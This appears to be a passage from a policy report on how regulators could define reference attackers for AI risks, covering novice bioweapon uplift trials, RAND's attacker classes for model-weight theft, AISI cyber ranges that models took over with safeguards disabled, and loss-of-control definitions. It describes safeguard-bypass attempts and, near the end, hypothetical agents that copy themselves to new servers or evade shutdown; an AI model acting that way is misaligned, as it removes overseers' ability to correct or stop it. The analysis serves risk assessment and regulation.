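### The case for letting developers choose

FERC took more than three years from its first order to its approval of the benchmark storm, and AI developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors clearly had this pace in mind when they allowed a verifier's licence to be revoked for obsolete methods.

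Rapid AI progress is a better argument against fixing the test than against fixing the description of the attacker. A set of exam questions may become useless within months as models improve. A person with no scientific training and six months to spare changes little from year to year, although the other AI tools available to that person will change. A regulator could keep the description of the attacker stable and update the test more often.

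Companies also know more about their own systems than outsiders do. They have seen how people try to misuse them, can test models before anyone outside has access, and employ many of the people who know how the safeguards work. But a common scenario can draw on that expertise too. NERC's drafting team, which came mostly from the power industry, defined one benchmark storm for the whole industry.

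AI products also differ widely. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. A company that publishes its weights can do neither, so it has to rely on what it taught the model or left out of its training before release. A scenario in which the attacker opens several accounts makes little sense for published weights. The grid standard handled differences between utilities by keeping one storm and adjusting it for latitude and local geology, which suggests that regulators could adapt a scenario to different AI products rather than abandon it. The adjustment would be harder for AI because no physical formula exists for it.

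Finally, a detailed public scenario could show attackers which methods the safeguards aren't designed to stop, so a regulator might have to keep the details secret, as the NRC does.

### The case against

If every developer chooses its own scenario, outsiders can't compare the results. One company might ask novices to spend an afternoon with its model, while another gives trained biologists several weeks. Both could report that their models provided no significant help. The second result would be much more reassuring, but a customer or legislator who read only the conclusions would think the two models equally safe.

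Developers also have money at stake, because assuming a stronger attacker means more expensive safeguards, more refusals that annoy honest customers and perhaps a delayed release. When Congresswoman Sara Jacobs and her colleagues published their plans for AI safety legislation, she said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In a coalition letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other signatories ask that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. They also argue that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

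The dispute over a bill that Anthropic drafted shows how self-interest can affect the rules. Politico reported in October that the company had privately offered lawmakers a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The draft would also override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. A spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June.

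Hashim (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. He thought it read as though business interests had won. Nobody outside the company can be sure of its motives, but whatever they were, the draft turns a harm threshold written for reporting and planning into the condition for government action. Officials would have to show that a catastrophe was close before they could intervene.

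A developer that sets its own test can change it after seeing the result. California's law allows large developers to revise their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Some revisions will be improvements, like NERC's revision of its second storm, and others may only make the test easier to pass. Readers of the justification have no common scenario to compare the change against.

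Industry would still have influence if a regulator chose the scenario, and its influence was strong in both the nuclear and grid cases. But each of those industries had a single scenario, so critics could focus on it, and a correction would apply to every company at once.

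## Biological misuse by a person without expert training

AI developers come closest to a shared reference scenario when they describe a person without expert training who uses a model to make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of six of the industry body's member companies. All six had a similar capability threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them.

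### What the frameworks specify

To turn this idea into a test, a regulator would have to specify the attacker's skill, money and time, what help the model gives, and how much harm the attack could cause. The table compares the thresholds for such attackers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

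| Part of the scenario | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | No level given |
| Money and equipment | No figure | No figure | "Low to medium" resources |
| Time | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Model's contribution | "Meaningful" help in creating known threats | "Significantly" helps to make or obtain weapons and use them | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
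| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | None given | No generative AI |
| Harm | No scale in the threshold | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic's threshold used to be more exact. In May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialist expertise, and compared the result with what that person could do using 2023 online resources. The 2026 wording leaves out the funding, the time limit and the comparison. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

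Yet the same policy's second threshold, for novel weapons, gives many of the details that the first one lacks, so a developer can evidently describe an attacker in numbers. The attacker is a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhD graduates. The model replaces expertise that only a few hundred leading specialists might have, and the result could be at least as bad as COVID-19.

Google DeepMind uses the phrase "reference scenarios", but its framework does not describe them. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says only that the company drew on published research, case studies, surveys and its own experts, and that its harm estimates are highly uncertain because there is so little data. One critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. There are good reasons to keep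 such scenarios private, as the NRC does with the details of its assumed attacker. But the NRC writes its scenario as the regulator, whereas Google DeepMind writes the scenarios its own models have to pass.

### How much help is significant

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" and that each developer must use its own judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's threshold, noting that it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

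Even a number would be ambiguous unless the regulator specified whether it measured the relative or absolute increase in novices' success rate. If a model raises that rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the rate is five times higher, but only four more novices per thousand succeed. An increase from 50% to 60% multiplies the rate by only 1.2 but adds a hundred successful novices per thousand. The absolute increase is the better measure of danger here because it determines how many more people could carry out an attack.

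"Significant" also has a statistical meaning. A trial may find "no significant uplift" because the model hardly helps or because the trial had too few participants to tell. A developer could use that phrase to report either result.

The measured effect of a model also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without AI, and five successive models each add two percentage points. The last model adds ten points over a fixed baseline but only two over its predecessor, so a developer using a moving baseline might never cross its threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The report also cautions that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

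Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI to decide whether they have crossed the threshold. In deciding whether to release a model, it may also consider whether rival models offer the same abilities with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single company, since an attacker would probably use the model with weaker safeguards. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest.

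### A record with almost no attacks

Bioterrorism has been very rare, as Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, and most known attempts failed. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people, and the FBI blamed a scientist at a government laboratory. No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, and no public evidence links a biological attack to help from a modern AI model.

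NERC had thousands of days of measurements, so it could extend a curve from moderate storms to severe ones. A handful of failed attacks is too little data to do the same for biological misuse. Fifty years without a terrorist epidemic are consistent with any yearly risk from zero to about 6%, because even at 6% there would be roughly a one-in-twenty chance of no epidemic in fifty years. Nearly all of those years also came before AI models could help.

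### From a written test to a laboratory

Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much a model can help. The easiest way is a written test, and models do very well on these. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. On written biology tests, novices with access to models have been about four times as accurate as novices without access (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9).

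Results from laboratory work have been different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work, without instruction, on five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Random assignment gave 76 of them the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

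The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had models (5.2%). The ratio of the second rate to the first was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. For the difference between the rates, a standard formula gives a 95% interval from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the group with models.

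Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the work and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Several things could explain the gap between written tests and laboratory work. A novice may not notice that an answer is wrong, or know what to ask next. Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but use varied widely from person to person, and 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

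These results support the sceptics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) reviewed the earlier research and found it new, often speculative and weak in its methods. It concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. The trial was the kind of rigorous test the paper called for, and it found no clear benefit on its main measure, even though the researchers had removed the filters and supplied a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would also have to find the materials and set up the laboratory.

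One objection to the sceptics is that the trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants could not study at home and had about 156 hours in total, while a determined attacker might spend a year. An average can also hide much larger gains among a few unusually able and persistent novices, who matter most.

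Both sides have a point, but they are partly answering different questions. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn large numbers of ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers within two months, but weak evidence on whether they doubled a small success rate. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%.

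### From a laboratory to an attack

A person who can do the laboratory work would also have to want to cause an epidemic, avoid being caught and release something that spreads. The National Academy of Medicine's *CEPI Workshop Agenda* (2026), for a meeting that August, still listed capability thresholds and the step from digital help to physical results among the gaps in the evidence.

Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, estimated the whole chain for a lone attacker or a very small group. He divided the population into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. In simplified form, his model is

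yearly risk = Σ (people in group × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try × chance of an epidemic)

Righetti then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of the science and engineering graduates to make a virus, and also helped attackers produce plans that an expert panel would judge satisfactory. In this scenario, the yearly risk of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. The upper end of the trial's interval for its core tasks is 7 percentage points, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of this scenario. The comparison is rough because making a complete virus is harder than the trial's separate tasks, and a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

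The estimated risk of 1.0% a year matches that of the grid's benchmark storm, but it is far less certain. Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, or from about once in 670 years to once in eight years, so the upper end is more than 80 times the lower. In Riley and Love's power-law estimate for a storm like the one in 1859, the upper end of the 95% interval was about 21 times the lower.

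The number of people who would try is the hardest part to check, because no test of a model can measure it. Righetti assumed that about 3 in every 100 million science and engineering graduates would try in a given year, and that AI would double this rate. The estimated risk is proportional to the number of people who would try, so if only a tenth as many in each group would, it falls from 1.0% to 0.1%.

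Other estimates come from asking experts directly for the final figure. In 2025, 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records estimated the likelihood in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 people about a similar outbreak for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, before and after the respondents learned the result of the laboratory trial.

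| Source | Yearly risk without the added AI ability | AI ability assumed | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | Matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | Enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| Righetti | 0.15% | Enables 10% more graduates to make a virus and helps plan attacks | 1.0% |
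| Righetti's 11 reviewers | 0.1% | Same | 0.6% |
| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | Raises novices' success in the trial fivefold | 0.7% |

These medians are closer together than the evidence justifies. Righetti counted only attacks by individuals and tiny groups, while Parry and colleagues also included accidents such as laboratory leaks. Much of the work also comes from a small circle of researchers who helped with one another's studies, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Individual forecasts also differed widely. Among Parry and colleagues' respondents, the middle half of the first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

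The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the virologists by early 2026. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, yet Parry and colleagues' respondents put the risk at 0.3%, and at 0.2% after seeing the result of the laboratory trial. The two surveys asked different people, which may explain part of the gap. Experts had probably also read too much into a written test and corrected their view after the laboratory trial.

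### From this year's model to next year's

Even a perfect trial would measure only the models it used. Developers released two new models while Hong and colleagues' trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. Magnetic records from 1993 are still useful for estimating solar storms because the sun has not changed, but a finding that 2025 models gave novices little help is much weaker evidence about 2027 models.

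Forecasters have not filled this gap reliably. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030, which was at least five years too late. But Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 27% of the trial participants who had models to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists among the respondents did worst, with a median forecast of 40%. Because forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a written test but overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory, a regulator can't adjust all their predictions in the same direction.

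After learning the result, the respondents predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That would be slow progress, but progress could be much faster if models learned to guide someone through a task on video, or if automated laboratories did more of the manual work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

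A regulator could repeat the same trial with new models every year. The results would give forecasters a record to check their predictions against, although it would always be slightly out of date. The definitions would have to stay the same from year to year, but developers often revise theirs. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic (2026) says it changed the threshold for novel weapons in May to track the threat more closely. The change may well be an improvement, but it makes results from before and after it harder to compare.

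### What the safeguards have to withstand

Some developers no longer wait for proof that a model crosses the threshold. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks for a user, as having "High" biological capability. This is sensible when a trial takes months and may not give a clear answer. It also makes knowing the exact size of the uplift less urgent than knowing how strong the safeguards are.

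The frameworks are vague here too. OpenAI's requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's requires the company to reduce it to an "acceptable level". Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe, a word its threshold also uses without defining. Its plan for its own models is more definite, and includes filters at least as robust as its first set of "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen users' requests and the model's answers. But this standard only compares new filters with old ones, and does not specify how skilled or persistent an attacker they must stop.

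The scenario would also have to state which other defences are in place. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from tricking models into ignoring their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The companies control only the first measure. If a developer may assume that screening works, its own filters can be weaker, and someone else must ensure that sellers screen. The NRC's division of duties for aircraft attacks depends on other bodies in the same way.

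## Cyber attack and model theft

Filters against biological misuse work only while the developer controls the model, because anyone who copies the weights can run it elsewhere without the filters. Developers therefore need to protect the weights from theft, and they need a reference attacker to plan against, much like the design-basis threat for a nuclear plant. They also need to stop customers from using the model to break into other people's systems. Evaluators need a reference target to judge how well a model could carry out such attacks, and they use simulated company networks.

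### Five classes of attacker

The most detailed reference attackers for AI come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024), a US research organisation, wrote to give companies and policymakers a shared vocabulary. RAND divides hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the people, skills, time, money and access behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted the definitions in a follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*:

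| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
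| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class of attacker can also do everything the weaker classes can. RAND matched the classes to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3, for example, can "likely thwart" an OC3 attacker. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, saying that a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. RAND does not give a probability for either phrase.

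Like the nuclear design-basis threat, RAND's five classes describe attackers by their numbers, skills and resources, and include insiders. Neither scheme needs a return period. The NRC chose the attacker to defend against and keeps the details secret, while RAND published all five classes and left the choice among them to others. RAND also stressed that its lists of security measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

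RAND relied on expert judgement to decide what each class of attacker could do. It interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 methods of stealing weights. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then generally assigned the defence against a method to the lowest security level whose attacker could feasibly use that method, and revised the results in further consultations.

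The experts mostly agreed about weak attackers but disagreed about strong ones. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. NERC's storm models likewise differed mainly in their upper limits. A regulator could adopt SL1 or SL2 with some confidence that most experts would choose similar measures. At SL4 or SL5, the measures would depend much more on which experts the regulator asked.

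A class also describes a single operation, but a company may face many. RAND estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of stopping each such operation and faces ten in one year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A rule that only required a company to be "likely" to stop a single attack could therefore leave a frequent target quite exposed.

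### The attackers that developers plan for

In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for dangerous misuse capabilities from RAND's SL2 to its own "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the added protections cover insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. They include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a 24-hour incident response team.

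Anthropic's standard, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need protection against states as well, especially if its models began to speed up AI research dramatically. The evaluation criticised Anthropic for not giving a numerical threshold that its security had to meet.

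The EU code's compulsory list of attackers is similar, so the minimum in all three cases is closest to OC3. That is a reasonable minimum for a private company, which can test an OC3 defence fairly realistically by hiring ten skilled professionals to attack it for several months. But the intelligence services that the minimum leaves out probably have the strongest reasons to steal a frontier model.

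The OC3 class also includes both criminal groups, which have to get into the network, and senior researchers, who may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped them together because defending against each takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company that passed a test against outsiders would therefore still have to show that it could stop an employee.

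A regulator would also have to do more than set an attacker class. In a separate study, RAND compared how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries enforce security standards and concluded that requirements must be accompanied by capable institutions, compliance checks and means of enforcement.

### Progress towards the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Since then, most of the public progress has been in planning. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, published a first draft of a standard a year later. It aims for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

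The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the OC5 attacker as its starting point. Its listed contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse every part of it. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. Companies would keep their most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections, and the weights in smaller enclaves within it.

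Physical limits would also restrict how fast data could leave an enclave. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes of storage. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief would need about 185 days to copy 2 terabytes. The limit would work even if other defences failed and nobody knew how the thief got in.

The limit would also make it harder to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might become infeasible. They leave open whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help, and whether long-distance links can be secured against state attackers at all. They found that commercial AI chips lacked some of the necessary protections.

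Isolation suits a company that uses its model mainly for its own research. It is much harder to combine with selling access to millions of customers, and RAND thought companies would need more research before they could do both at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues therefore mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating AI research, where the most valuable uses of a model may be internal.

A limit on data flow does not protect algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scheme to cover these insights. The experts they consulted were most worried about spies who recruit or befriend staff, and about staff who talk too freely. Two companies could therefore plan for the same OC4 attacker and need quite different defences, depending on whether they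 were protecting weights or insights.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Government help would make it easier to vet staff, and agencies could share what they know about foreign operations. But it would still be hard to show that a company had reached SL5. The NRC can test a nuclear plant by sending a mock attack team, but a realistic test of SL5 would require 1,000 people with secret techniques, years of work and a billion dollars, which no tester can provide. An inspector would have to rely largely on checking individual defences and on expert judgement of how well they work together.

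### Many incidents but no useful return period

Cyber attacks happen all the time, unlike giant solar storms or epidemics started by terrorists. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical software vulnerabilities reported over a decade. The WannaCry attack infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya cost its victims more than $10 billion. It might seem possible to fit a curve to such incidents and estimate the 1-in-100-year attack, as NERC did for storms.

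The curve would probably be too low, because the most capable attackers try to avoid detection. A magnetometer records a storm whether or not anyone is looking for one, but RAND says most advanced hacking groups go unnoticed for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate the threat.

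Attackers also respond to defences. If a company secures its servers, spies may try to bribe its staff instead. A low number of past thefts may mean the defences work, or only that the models were not yet worth stealing. RAND knew of one leading model, or arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly, which is far too few cases to estimate a rate.

The third difficulty is how quickly AI changes what attackers can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with a given reliability, based on how many hours they would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend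 too.

The difference is large over the time that regulation takes. NERC had 18 months to write its first storm standard. In that time, the length of task AI can complete would grow about fivefold if it doubled every eight months and about fourteenfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. AI progress also has no regular cycle like the sun's that a statistical model could account for, and its rate of growth has been changing.

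### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Because past attacks are a poor guide, evaluators directly test what a model can do. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. Taking over The Last Ones, a simulated company network, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

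AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges. Multiplying a model's computing budget by a given factor improved its performance by a roughly constant amount, and performance had not levelled off at the largest budgets tested. A result therefore applies only to the budget the evaluators allowed.

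No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had finished the range in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It did not complete Cooling Tower. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed both ranges. AISI pointed out that its view of the frontier could therefore change considerably without a new model release.

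AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security. Its designers modelled likely threats and reviewed the design's security, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Unlike in The Last Ones, they did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

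On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Reported | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
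| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability under the same conditions, since a model with a success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of that result.

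Three of those conditions made the task easier. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff defended the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version of the model to break into a well-run company.

Even so, the test soon lost much of its value. AISI had thought it would hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The first success on the small network came only about eight months before complete success on the hardened one. Zero Energy can still show whether a weaker model has caught up, but it can no longer rank models that always succeed.

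The NCSC responded to the result by saying that organisations needed to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### Whether the models are "Critical"

Evaluators also need a threshold to compare such results with. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out threat scenarios that Meta has identified as potentially catastrophic. This is similar to using a reference scenario, but Meta chooses the scenarios itself.

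A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. The Zero Energy result, published in December, is further evidence on that question.

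The result mainly supports the second route, because the models had to find their own way through a network that its designers had tried to secure. The evidence for the first route is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, included attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

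Either route is enough under OpenAI's definition, so failing the "Elite" challenges does not rule out the rating. Treating the model as "Critical" is sensible for deciding on safeguards, because a company that had to wait for proof against a fully defended network might release the model before it had that proof. The test is weaker evidence of what would happen in a real attack, and a sceptic could argue that a network without defenders is not a "hardened target", a phrase the threshold does not define.

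AISI obtained its result without OpenAI's safeguards, so those safeguards need their own test. OpenAI reported in September that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, OpenAI also monitors accounts and places stricter limits on users it considers risky, while an attacker would usually need many answers rather than one. The refusal rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the combined safeguards would stop an attacker with a given amount of time and skill.

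### What a test without defenders can show

A success on an undefended network shows that a model can find weaknesses and combine them into a complete attack, but not that it could do so unnoticed. AISI noted in its April evaluation that models were not penalized for actions that would have triggered security alerts. In a real company, an alert in the first hour might end an attack that needs five hours. An undefended test may therefore rank a fast but easily detected model above a slower one that would be more dangerous in practice.

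A failure can be more informative than a success. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over Zero Energy, so it would probably do no better against the same network with a security team watching. But that inference holds only if the evaluators got the best out of the model, since a model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones. When the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network, only Claude Mythos finished at first. A cheap piece of additional software then closed the gap between the models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*.

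RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include active defenders. AISI also said in April that it would work on ranges with monitoring and incident response. Active defenders would make the tests more realistic, but evaluators would have to decide how good those defenders should be. CISA, the US cyber security agency, recently had teams break into two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Both attacks succeeded, but only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the first intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). A model that would fail against the more alert organisation might easily succeed against the other, so a test with defenders needs a reference defender as well as a reference network.

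### When a cheap attacker gets a powerful model

RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024 by human labour and money, and scored what each class could do at the time. AI may change those scores a great deal. An OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, and OC2's $10,000 would pay for 59. Defences that once stopped an attacker with either budget may no longer do so if the attacker can use a comparable model without safeguards.

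An attacker could steal such a model, so the security of its weights also affects everyone else's networks. An attacker could also wait for a developer to publish the weights of a model that is nearly as good. The Decoder reports that open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on The Last Ones. If the same gap applied to the Astra models, anyone could download an open model of similar ability around the middle of 2027. It could take longer, because AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps.

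## Loss of control, a scenario with no precedent

Nobody has yet lost control of an AI model in the sense that worries regulators. For bioterrorism, a regulator can study the few past attacks, but for loss of control there are only test results, some minor incidents and measurements of how fast AI is improving.

### What the term covers

The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, defines it more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A model that kept running for an hour after its developer tried to stop it would arguably meet the Code's definition, but it would not meet the report's if engineers could cut the power.

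*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats the difference as a matter of degree. It rates scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). An agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) that deleted a hospital's records and then stopped would rate high on severity but low on persistence. An agent that kept copying itself to new servers might be more worrying, even if it did little damage at first.

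The Code also asks companies to consider a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its access to tools and systems. These correspond closely to the "means, motive and opportunity" that METR, the non-profit evaluator, looked for in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The panel's definition adds failure to recover. A loss of control in the strict sense therefore requires four things: a model able to escape control, a tendency to try, an opportunity to succeed, and people who cannot undo the result. In simplified form,

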